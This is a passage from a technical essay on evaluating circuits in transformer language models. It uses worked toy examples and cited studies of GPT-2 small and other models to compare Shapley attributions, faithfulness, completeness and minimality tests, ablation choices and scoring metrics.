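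This is a problem with stopping at pairs, since a complete list of interactions would include the three-way effect. But such a list is as long as the original table of scores. Aghilar and colleagues propose a shorter summary with three numbers per component. They calculate how much the component adds to every group of the others and define

*unique part = smallest gain*

*redundant part = gain when alone − smallest gain*

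*synergistic part = largest gain − gain when alone*

A adds 8 alone, 6 with either B or C, and 4 with both. Its unique part is 4, its redundant part is 8 − 4 = 4, and its synergistic part is 8 − 8 = 0. B adds 3 alone or with C, and 1 whenever A is active, so its unique part is 1, its redundant part is 2, and its synergistic part is 0.

| Head | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
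| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| P | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Q | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| S or W, in the chain | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Q and W have similar Shapley values but opposite profiles. Q is entirely redundant, and W is useless without S. Readers still can't tell from the summary whether P or Q normally writes the answer, because their profiles differ by only 1 point.

It also doesn't divide the credit. A head's three parts add up to its largest gain, so A, B and C get 8, 3 and 3 points. These sum to 14, the same total as restoring the heads one at a time. Because the parts depend on the smallest and largest gains, one unusual combination of heads can determine them.

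### Ten heads in every combination

Aghilar and colleagues computed Shapley values for ten heads from the name circuit in GPT-2 small: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token classes. Ten heads have 1,024 combinations, few enough to run them all. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, and measured the logit difference on five samples of 30 prompts each. The experiment took about 21 minutes on a single CPU.

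Name mover 10.0 has a unique part of −0.245, a redundant part of 0.010 and a synergistic part of 1.018. When it is the only active head of the ten, it lowers the logit difference by 0.235, but in the most favorable combination it raises it by 0.783. Aghilar and colleagues report as their main finding that activation patching barely detects heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, even though these heads contribute a lot in combination with others.

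That claim depends on an unusual definition of activation patching. The patching score here is a head's gain when it is restored alone, with the other nine chosen heads ablated. A name mover can't be expected to have much effect in that state, because it lacks the S-inhibition heads' output, which indicates which name to avoid. Wang and colleagues found heads 10.0 and 9.9 by patching them in an otherwise intact network, where both had large direct effects. So the result shows that these heads depend on others, but not that ordinary patching fails to detect them.

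The scores also change with the choice of heads. Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger set of 26 heads, so restoring one head alone left more of the others ablated. The gain from restoring S-inhibition head 8.6 alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017, and the gain for name mover 9.6 fell from 0.153 to −0.299.

Head 9.6 has the strangest profile of the ten, with a unique part of −1.214, a redundant part of 1.368 and a synergistic part of only 0.038. In the worst of the 512 combinations of the other nine heads, it lowers the logit difference by more than a point, and in the best it raises it by just 0.19. Aghilar and colleagues explain this as the behavior of a backup, but they label 9.6 a name mover in their own tables, as Wang and colleagues did. A negative unique part means only that the head lowers the logit difference in at least one combination. It doesn't indicate a backup,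 since Q, which is only a backup, has a unique part of zero.

For pairs, Aghilar and colleagues calculate the interaction in every combination of the remaining heads. They report the largest positive value as the pair's synergy and the size of the largest negative value as its redundancy. These are the averages for four groups of pairs, in the ten-head and 26-head experiments:

| Pairs | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
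|---|---|---|---|---|
| induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| name movers with each other | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| S-inhibition with each other | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| duplicate-token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

The synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads is the most convincing result. It is the largest of the four in both experiments, with almost no redundancy, and it is what one would expect from a chain like S and W, since the S-inhibition heads read what the induction heads write. (The paper names one of these pairs as the strongest, with synergy exceeding redundancy by 0.193. That can't be right if the average difference for the four pairs is 0.380.)

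The redundancy between duplicate-token and induction heads in the ten-head experiment also fits the known circuit, in which both help detect the repeated name, but it comes from a single pair.

The claim about name movers is much weaker. Aghilar and colleagues say that heads with the same role, including the name movers, are mainly redundant with one another. But in their ten-head results, the name movers show more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), and the S-inhibition heads also show more synergy. In the 26-head experiment, redundancy narrowly exceeds synergy for both groups, but that experiment counts a fourth head as a name mover. At most, these results suggest that name movers are redundant in some combinations and synergistic in others.

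## Completeness and the other tests of a proposed circuit

A Shapley value gives every head a share of the credit. A circuit is more of a yes-or-no claim: these heads produce the behavior, and an explanation can leave out the rest. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such a claim, called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. All three rely on F, the average logit difference when a researcher keeps only the listed components and ablates everything else. With M for the full model and C for the circuit, the definitions are

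*faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|*

*incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|*

*minimality score of v = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|*

A circuit is faithful if the faithfulness gap is small. It is complete if the incompleteness is small for every subset K of the circuit, meaning that the circuit and the model stay close when the same parts are removed from both. When K is empty, the incompleteness equals the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is also faithful. A circuit is minimal if every component v has a high minimality score for at least one choice of K.

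### The claim that A is the circuit

Suppose someone looks at heads A, B and C and claims that A is the circuit. A alone scores 8 of the 10 points, so the claim looks 80% faithful. Now take K to be A itself. Removing A from the circuit leaves nothing, which scores 0, but removing A from the model leaves B and C, which score 6. The claim fails completeness by 6 points. Here are the results for A and some other candidates:

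| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness | Parts removed (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | A |
| B and C | 4 | 8 | B and C |
| A and B | 1 | 3 | A |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | any |

The last circuit is the whole network, so it matches trivially. Minimality guards against this by requiring that removing each head change the score substantially in at least one setting. Removing B while A and C are active lowers the score by 1 point, which a researcher might dismiss as noise. Removing B when A is already gone lowers it by 3, from 6 to 3, so B stays in the circuit.

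Completeness is the most direct test of whether a clean component has partial contributors around it. A clean head that produces most of the behavior will usually look faithful, whether or not other heads could produce it too. The completeness test removes that head, A, from both the circuit and the full model. If A alone produced the behavior, the model would then score 0, but it scores 6. A clean head is also the obvious choice for K, whereas the researcher has to search for a revealing K when no head stands out.

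The completeness test does not measure how much credit each component deserves. Head P alone matches the full model, with a gap of 0, but a circuit containing only P is incomplete by 9 points because P's backup, Q, takes over when P is removed. The test therefore requires Q in the circuit, even though Q writes nothing in a normal run.

### How the name circuit scored

The 26-head circuit for the name task had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues then looked for subsets K that would show the circuit to be incomplete. Ten random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as the name movers, gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete.

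They also ran a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. Removing the sets it found from both the circuit and the model left gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets are hard to interpret. One contains a head that suppresses the right name, an induction head and both previous-token heads. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the subsets, so the worst gap could be larger.

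Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the eight backups, the two suppressors and three heads that play a less clear-cut part in detecting the repeated name. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. Judged on faithfulness alone, the naive circuit is better than the full one, because it matches the model more closely with half as many heads.

The completeness test reverses that verdict, at least on the easier subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the model kept much more of its performance than the naive circuit did. This is unsurprising for the name movers, since the model loses only 5% without them and the naive circuit has no backups. But the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits, so the 13 extra heads, many of them partial contributors, fixed the failures on the easier subsets but not the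 worst ones.

To test minimality, Wang and colleagues chose by hand, for each head, a set K of other heads to remove first, usually the rest of its class. Every head's minimality score was at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold, and the scores varied widely. With the other two duplicate-token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 lowered the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60. For each of two backup heads, the drop was only from 0.45 to 0.41.

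Head 9.6, a name mover, passed even though removing it after the other two name movers raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11. The formula uses only the size of the change, not its direction, so the increase still counts as evidence that the head belongs in the circuit.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Wang and colleagues had no fixed standard for how small a gap had to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests instead of judgment. They also defined a circuit as a set of connections between components, whereas Wang and colleagues kept each chosen head with all its connections. Keeping all the connections makes the test weaker, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out, because the components can then use connections that nobody identified as part of the circuit.

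Shi and colleagues designed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the other way round. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** After someone removes the circuit, the score of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out what an irrelevant connection looks like, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new connections, at least 1,000 times per circuit. A real connection had to beat 90% of these.

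The tests covered six circuits. Two are in small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The induction circuit is in a two-layer toy model. The docstring circuit is in a four-layer toy model and predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function. The name circuit and the "greater-than" circuit are both in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

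| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| two hard-coded circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| induction | fail | pass | pass |
| docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| names | fail | fail | fail |
| greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The result of the one test that the docstring circuit passed is doubtful. The appendix to the same paper reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections stood out from the irrelevant ones, which would mean that the circuit failed the test.

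The strict tests can also give odd results. The equivalence test considers how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores a hundredth of a logit too low on every input fails, while one that scores 5 too high on half the inputs and 5 too low on the other half passes. The independence test also ignores the size of what remains after the circuit is removed. If removing A always left exactly 6 points, the remainder wouldn't vary with the model's score, and the claim that A is the circuit would pass. Passing either test means only that the researchers detected no departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the tests miss a real one.

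The name circuit's failure on minimality doesn't contradict its earlier pass, because the two tests differ. Shi and colleagues remove one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, which is equivalent to always using an empty K in the earlier test. A backup looks useless under those conditions. They could delete about 20% of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Some of that 20% may well be connections to backups, which the circuit would need to pass a completeness test.

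Still, the circuits are not arbitrary. In a more lenient test, the name and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the model's size.

### Parts that cancel

The formulas themselves can also give misleading results. In the forum post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one, and that a circuit can pass all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that passes them too.

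In a hypothetical network, head X always adds 10 points to the score, Y always adds 5, and Z always subtracts 5, so the full network scores 10. X alone also scores 10, and removing X leaves a score of 0 in both the circuit and the full network. By the formula, X is a complete circuit, although Y and Z each change the score by 5 points on every input. Adding Y makes the circuit less complete, because X and Y together score 15 rather than 10. Adding Z as well restores the match. X alone and the circuit of all three heads both pass every test.

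The naive name circuit's excellent faithfulness may come from omissions that offset each other. Leaving out the suppressors raises its score, and leaving out other helpful heads lowers it.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, responds by splitting faithfulness into two scores. Both use a curve of the circuit's performance, as a fraction of the model's, across several circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best. X and Y together have a fraction of 1.5, which improves the CPR and worsens the CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding the components that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what hurts its performance.

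The difference matters for the claim of completeness in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studies how models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. In the paper's account, "reader" heads copy the labels of matching examples, and "brake" heads push against the most recent label. Gao and Gao kept a set of named heads in Qwen3-4B and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the final position with outputs from comparable prompts. They scored the result by the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

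With symbols as labels, the intact model scored 0.55, and a set of 79 heads scored 0.28 lower. Gao and Gao then enlarged the set to 189 heads, which scored 0.89 *higher* than the intact model. They describe this circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The larger set is a good list of the heads that help, but it reproduces the model poorly. By Wang and colleagues' formula, however, the faithfulness gap grew from 0.28 to 0.89, more than the intact model's entire score, because many of the heads left out were lowering the score.

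### Redundancy and the smallest circuit

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incompleteness mainly to OR gates, where any one of several inputs is enough. They contrast these with AND gates, which need every input, and ADDER gates, whose inputs add up. P and Q come close to an OR gate, while the chain in which head S steers head W is an AND gate.

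They show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. So a researcher who wants a small, faithful circuit will discard each OR gate's backup inputs, and will be right to do so by those two criteria. The preference for small circuits also favors a clean component over its partial neighbors.

Their remedy is to run the search both ways. Corrupting components in a normal run finds the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, while restoring them in a corrupted run finds the inputs to OR and ADDER gates. Components found only by the first search are therefore AND inputs, those found only by the second are OR inputs, and those found by both are ADDER inputs.

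This works well for clear-cut cases, but the labels for heads A, B and C depend on how large an effect a head needs to make a list. Removing them loses 4, 1 and 1 points, and restoring them gains 8, 3 and 3. With a threshold of 0.5 points, all three are in both lists and count as ADDER inputs. With a threshold of 2, A is still an ADDER input, but B and C become OR inputs. With a threshold of 5, A becomes an OR input, and B and C are in neither list. Chen and colleagues recognize that the two lists need matching scales and propose a score for checking this, but heads whose effects partly overlap do not form a pure gate at any scale.

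*K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) builds redundancy into the definition of a circuit. It looks for the smallest set of heads where removing the whole set drops performance below a threshold, but restoring any K of them brings it back above. With K set to 1, P and Q qualify together but neither does alone. For Gemma-9B, the paper used a K of 10. It measured performance by how well a simple classifier could tell right from wrong examples using the model's final internal state, so the results concern the information in that state more than the model's answers.

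Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation adds heads that start to matter once the known ones are ablated.

"Smallest" also needs a definition. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality, all relative to some test of whether a circuit is faithful. With a pass mark of 5 as the test, they work out like this for the three heads:

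| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | at least one component is indispensable | A and B |
| locally minimal | no single component can go | B and C |
| subset-minimal | no group of components can go | B and C |
| cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit is smaller | A |

B and C together pass the mark with 6 points, and both are needed, so they are as good a circuit as A by every standard except size. Only the strictest grade singles out A, and it is based on the number of heads, which doesn't measure how much of the behavior each head produces in the intact network.

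A circuit can be locally minimal without being subset-minimal when its parts cancel each other out. In the network with X, Y and Z, removing Y or Z alone breaks the match, but removing both leaves it intact. Hadad and colleagues prove that discarding components one by one leads to a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The name circuit doesn't seem to meet this condition, since Shi and colleagues found that its faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more connections.

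Sometimes there is no small circuit. Gao and Gao calculated that no head in Qwen3-4B wrote more than 0.2 units of the answer directly, so an answer of 1.3 units needs at least seven heads. Removing any single head lowered the score by at most 0.14, while removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74. They haven't tried Wang and colleagues' version of minimality, which would test each head after removing others. The behavior is even more spread out in Llama-3.2-3B. None of the 288 heads tested singly changed the score by more than 0.12, but removing the 24 that ranked as brakes raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

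### Other meanings of "completeness"

Researchers use the word "completeness" for several other measurements, and the claim that A is the circuit does quite differently on them.

| What "complete" means | Result for A |
|---|---|
| circuit and model match after the same removals | fails by 6 points |
| little performance remains after removing the circuit | 60% remains |
| the credit scores add up to the whole effect | holds for 6, 2 and 2, but doesn't test A |
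| little of an attribution graph comes from error terms | about 80% accounted for, if A writes directly to the output |

The version based on what remains is common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which looks for circuits in image models, first puts performance on a scale from 0 to 1:

*normalized score = (F(circuit) − F(nothing)) / (F(model) − F(nothing))*

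It then defines completeness as the normalized score of the model *without* the circuit. Lower is better, so the paper reports 1 minus this score, which for A is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Chen and colleagues also measure what happens after removing the circuit, arguing that trying too few subsets K gives unreliable results. In Wang and colleagues' formula, this checks one subset, with K equal to the entire circuit.

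The test on that one subset can be very easy to pass. In one of the image models, the best circuits scored 99.6%, but randomly chosen circuits still scored 78.1%. A simple method for picking neurons reached 95.2%, although the neurons it picked were only 23.0% faithful by themselves, slightly worse than random ones. Breaking a network is easy, and a set of parts can be necessary without coming close to a full account of the behavior. Similarly, removing Head W destroys the behavior, but keeping only Head W gives a score of 0.

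Completeness is an even weaker test of a circuit when it means only that the components' contributions add up to the model's score. Gao and Gao split the score into the direct contributions of all the model's components, and the total matched the score to within about 0.05. They point out that this is an accounting identity, so it would hold just as well for a model nobody understood.

In Anthropic's attribution graphs, learned features replace the model's activations, and error terms make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Completeness in these graphs measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors. Anything a researcher prunes from the graph also counts as an error. If we apply the same idea to heads, keeping A and pruning B and C in the network where all three write directly to the output, A supplies 8 of the 10 units, so completeness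 is 80%. P would get 100% because Q is idle and supplies nothing. P alone therefore passes this completeness test perfectly, though it fails another test of the same name by 9 points.

Gao and Gao use another definition, under which a set of heads is complete if it has the same effect on new prompts as on the prompts used to choose it. This is a useful check for overfitting, but it could miss a backup on both sets of prompts.

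### Too many subsets

A full completeness test of the name circuit would cover all 67 million subsets of its heads, and each subset would require runs of both the circuit and the model.

Finding a small circuit also takes a lot of computation, and the amount depends on how strictly "minimal" is defined. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced quasi-minimal circuits, which a binary search can find in a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. For 144 heads, this is roughly 7 tests, while guaranteeing local minimality can take on the order of 144², or about 20,000.

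Hadad and colleagues found a shortcut to the smallest circuit using what they call blocking sets, groups of components whose removal makes every remaining circuit fail. With a pass mark of 5, the smallest blocking sets in the three-head example are A with B, and A with C. Any faithful circuit must include at least one member of each, so the smallest is A alone. This works only if adding components never breaks faithfulness. In practice, they list blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit and sometimes the circuit itself.

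A claim that a single component produces a behavior takes much less computation to test. A circuit with one head has only two subsets, the head itself and the empty set, so a researcher can run the decisive test in an afternoon.

### Unnatural models

A more basic objection is that these tests compare networks that never occur in normal use. The circuit network is further from normal use than the other, since the researcher has ablated both K and everything outside the circuit. A large gap might reflect damage to the remaining heads' inputs rather than a missing component.

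Two studies found evidence of this. When Gao and Gao replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, their named heads scored −0.79 on prompts with made-up words as labels. Keeping random heads instead gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so the test no longer measured anything about the circuit. When Shi and colleagues took the replacement values from corrupted prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the name circuit, which they attributed to artifacts of the data.

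Researchers usually respond by choosing less disruptive replacements and running random sets of heads through the same procedure. When the replacements were averages from matching prompts, Gao and Gao's named heads did clearly better than the random ones. This helps, but it can't rule out that removing a particular combination of heads has an unusual effect.

Hadad and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee by using software that proves statements about neural networks. The software certifies that a circuit's output stays close to the model's for every replacement value that a continuous range of inputs could produce. In four small image classifiers, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacement values met this standard. The circuits found with the certified method all met it, by construction, and were about the same size. But certification took around 90 minutes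 per circuit on one dataset, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary method, and the software can't yet handle large language models.

The objection is weaker for a developer who plans to delete A, because people will then use the unnatural model.

Researchers can test a circuit without ablation by using it to predict the model's mistakes on ordinary text. The name circuit depends on detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues wrote passages that repeat both names, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The result supports their account of the procedure,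 but it would be the same whether three heads or eleven copied the name.

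## How much the scores depend on how they are measured

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues chose keep 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the name task. That figure depends on several choices about how to run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they retested the name circuit with other reasonable settings, some scores were above 100% and others were below zero.

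### What goes in place of a removed part

Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything it writes. Replacing it with an average, or with the output from a comparable prompt, removes only what varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues show how much this choice matters in a tiny transformer whose true computation they know because it was compiled from a program. At every position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every input. The connection looks unnecessary when its signal is replaced with the one from another input, because nothing changes, but it looks essential when the signal is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the position information.

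The choice of what replaces a removed head's output can also determine whether one head gets the credit or several. Suppose head A can copy a name only because head D signals that a name comes next, and D writes the same signal in every sentence. If the replacement is zeros, removing D does as much damage as removing A. If it is the head's average output or its output on a corrupted prompt, removing D does nothing, because the replacement carries the same signal, and A seems to work alone. Miller and colleagues regard neither answer as wrong. They recommend zeros to a researcher who wants the name circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and averages to one who wants it to include only what chooses between the names.

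Replacing a component's output with an average can also give a different score from replacing it with an individual output, although both preserve what the prompts have in common. The name circuit scored lower when Miller and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with outputs from individual sentences instead of averages. When they used averages, the score rose steadily as they included more sentences. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

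The difference was much larger for a circuit that names the sport a famous athlete plays. There are three sports, so a model with all its components' outputs replaced by averages is right about a third of the time by chance. If the replacements instead come from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the model is never right, because they all favor a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% in that test. Miller and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the original study, which only tried to find where the model recalls the sport.

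Averages don't always produce the higher score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, in five Pythia models. With outputs from corrupted prompts as replacements, the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96%, depending on the model. With averages it ranged from 14% to 68%, and with zeros it fell to near chance in the larger models. The circuits may have done best with outputs from corrupted prompts because the search that selected them also used those outputs.

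Results from *MIB* fit that explanation. The benchmark evaluates circuits using replacement outputs from corrupted prompts, and circuits found with the same kind of replacement generally scored higher than those found with averages. They also scored higher than circuits found with "optimal ablation" (Li and Janson, 2024), which uses the constant replacement that does the least damage. However, MIB tested only a simplified version of optimal ablation, under conditions that favored the other methods.

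Some researchers corrupt the input by adding random noise to the vectors for its words. Miller and colleagues warn, citing Zhang and Nanda, that both noise and zeros can push a model far outside its normal range. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025) varied the amount of noise from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and got different circuits at different levels. The circuits were least consistent at around 0.2.

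### Whole components or single connections

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, but they tested it by keeping whole heads. Miller and colleagues ran the stricter test, which keeps only the listed connections and replaces the rest. The score rose to a median well over 100%. They find this concerning because the stricter test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. When they ablated at every word, without distinguishing between positions, the score fell.

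*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the opposite effect. It used ACDC to find the connections in its copying circuits. ACDC is an automated search that removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal hardly changes the output. The paper then ran two tests on the connections that the search had selected for every kind of input. The first test kept only those connections. The second kept all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them was in that set, which is closer to how most studies test circuits. Accuracy was higher in the second test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%.

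Keeping unlisted connections lowered the name circuit's score and raised the copying circuits' scores. Both results can be right because an unlisted connection may help or hurt the behavior. The unlisted connections between chosen heads seem to lower the logit difference on balance in the name circuit, but they supply most of the performance in the copying circuits.

The permissive test makes it easy to credit too few parts. Someone who lists one outgoing connection from a head but keeps all of them during the test may conclude that the listed connection is enough when the head actually works through a dozen. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit in the terms in which it was described. This means ablating connections to test a claim about connections, and ablating at particular words to test a claim about those words.

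### Restoring or corrupting

Researchers can corrupt a circuit in an original run or restore it in a corrupted one. They can also leave the circuit alone and patch everything else. Corrupting everything else in an original run should preserve the behavior, and restoring everything else in a corrupted run should recover none of it.

When two heads act as an OR gate, restoring one at a time shows that each is enough to produce the behavior on its own, but corrupting one at a time has no effect because the other head still works. When they act as an AND gate, restoring one at a time has no effect, but corrupting either one removes the behavior, which shows that both are necessary.

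Even two tests of sufficiency can give different scores. Suppose the proposed circuit consists only of head W, which S steers toward the right word. Restoring W's output from the original run in a corrupted run gives a score of 10, because S had already steered that output. Corrupting everything except W in an original run gives 0, because S is corrupted too and no longer steers W toward the right word.

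The general reason, according to Miller and colleagues, is that restored components bring in information that reached them through connections outside the circuit, whereas corrupting everything else forces the information to pass through the circuit. Corrupting everything else is therefore a stricter test of whether one component is enough, and a successful restoration alone is weak evidence that it is.

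### The score

Most studies use the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, or the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. To see how much this can matter, suppose that the logit difference in the three-head example is −5 with all heads inactive and 5 with all active, and that the two names are the only possible answers. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, turns KL divergence into a percentage with the formula

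*faithfulness = 1 − (KL with only the circuit kept) / (KL with everything removed)*

The logit difference and the probability need only the usual scaling, from 0% with nothing active to 100% with everything active.

| Heads kept | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| B | 30% | 11% | 58% |
| B and C | 60% | 73% | 94% |

A looks much more dominant when scores are measured in probability. Its score is less than three times B's in logit difference, but more than eight times B's in probability. Probabilities change little near 0 and 1, so B's 3 points of logit difference barely affect the probability when the wrong name is far ahead.

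KL divergence has nearly the reverse effect. It heavily penalizes a circuit that is confident in the wrong name, but once the right name is ahead, the remaining gap hardly counts. If a researcher requires a score of 90%, A is a faithful circuit by probability. By KL divergence, the pair B and C is also faithful, so A is dispensable. By logit difference, neither A nor the pair passes.

*MIB* uses the logit difference, following Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, but notes that no metric is perfect because the metric partly defines the task. The percentage of correct answers is cruder still because it records only whether each answer passes a threshold.

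### Scores of 3.48 and 0.07

The ratio of a circuit's score to the full model's should be 1 if they match perfectly, but published ratios can be far from 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how models read ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". The next token could be a comma if the politician signed the bill, or "was" if the bill begins a new clause. Hanna and Mueller looked for the learned features that favor one reading over the other.

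For this type of sentence, a circuit of 65 features in Pythia-70m scored 3.48, meaning its effect on the logit difference was more than three times the full model's. For a related type, a circuit in Gemma-2-2b scored only 0.07. Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit scored high because it lacked features that favor the comma, and the second scored low because it was too small. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the scores in Pythia moved toward 1, slowly and unevenly. Circuits needed many hundreds of features in Pythia, and thousands in Gemma, to score close to 1.

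The scoring may have contributed. Hanna and Mueller chose features by their effect on a difference in probabilities, then scored the circuits on a difference in logits. They also calculated the ratio for each sentence before averaging. The sentences are deliberately ambiguous, so the full model may have only a slight preference on some of them, and dividing by that small difference gives a very large ratio.

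Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.6. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 88%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 600%, which average to 338%. The second prompt dominates this result, even though the circuit is off by only 0.5 on that prompt and by 1 on the first.

Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the name task. Wang and colleagues had averaged before dividing. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores, and a few individual sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

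Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) investigated such outliers in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They selected a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence in a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 connections missed the ideal ratio of 1 by 0.27, but some larger circuits missed it by about 80. The worst ratios tended to occur on sentences where switching from the corrupted to the original input had little effect on the full model. When they measured the gap without dividing by this effect, it tended to be larger on sentences where the effect was large.

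They conclude that extreme ratios come mostly from the formula rather than from important connections missing from the circuit. A score of 3.48 or −2 is therefore a reason to check the undivided numbers before deciding that a circuit has too few components.

### Prompts behind the average

Division by small numbers doesn't explain all the variation between prompts. For the name circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for even the middle half of the sentences could span 50 percentage points. The model nearly always prefers the right name, and by a wide margin on average, so near-zero differences are probably too rare to explain that spread. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

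An average score of 80% for A could mean that A supplies 8 of the 10 points on every prompt, with B and C supplying the other 2. It could also mean that A supplies all 10 points on four prompts out of five and none on the fifth, where B and C are the whole mechanism. Distinguishing these cases requires the scores for individual prompts.

According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the name circuit can fail systematically on certain types of harmless input. A larger sample from the same templates will not reveal these failures if it contains no such inputs, so researchers have to search for prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

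### Which estimator ranks the components

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two of the fast estimators, EAP-IG and relevance patching, on six tasks in five models. The two estimators' rankings of the components on the same example had an average correlation of only 0.36.

As a result, the two estimators produce different circuits. For each circuit, the paper kept the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the two estimators' circuits had an overlap of 0.23, or 0.16 when the components were individual neurons. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. If the two circuits being compared are the same size, an overlap of 0.23 means they share about 37% of their components, and 0.56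 means about 72%.

EAP-IG gives high scores to MLP blocks whatever the task. In the two Gemma models, these blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits it found. An attention head with a clear role is therefore unlikely to get credit, and two tasks will appear to share a mechanism because the same large blocks rank highest in both.

The same estimator can also give different scores when the data change. Méloux and colleagues separated the variation in the model from the noise that the estimator adds. They first patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, so the effects themselves vary. When they estimated the effects with plain attribution patching on connections (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

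They then drew 100 new datasets from the same examples, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. The overlap between two of the resulting circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. If a component's place in the circuit depends on which examples were sampled, it is a poor candidate for full or partial credit.

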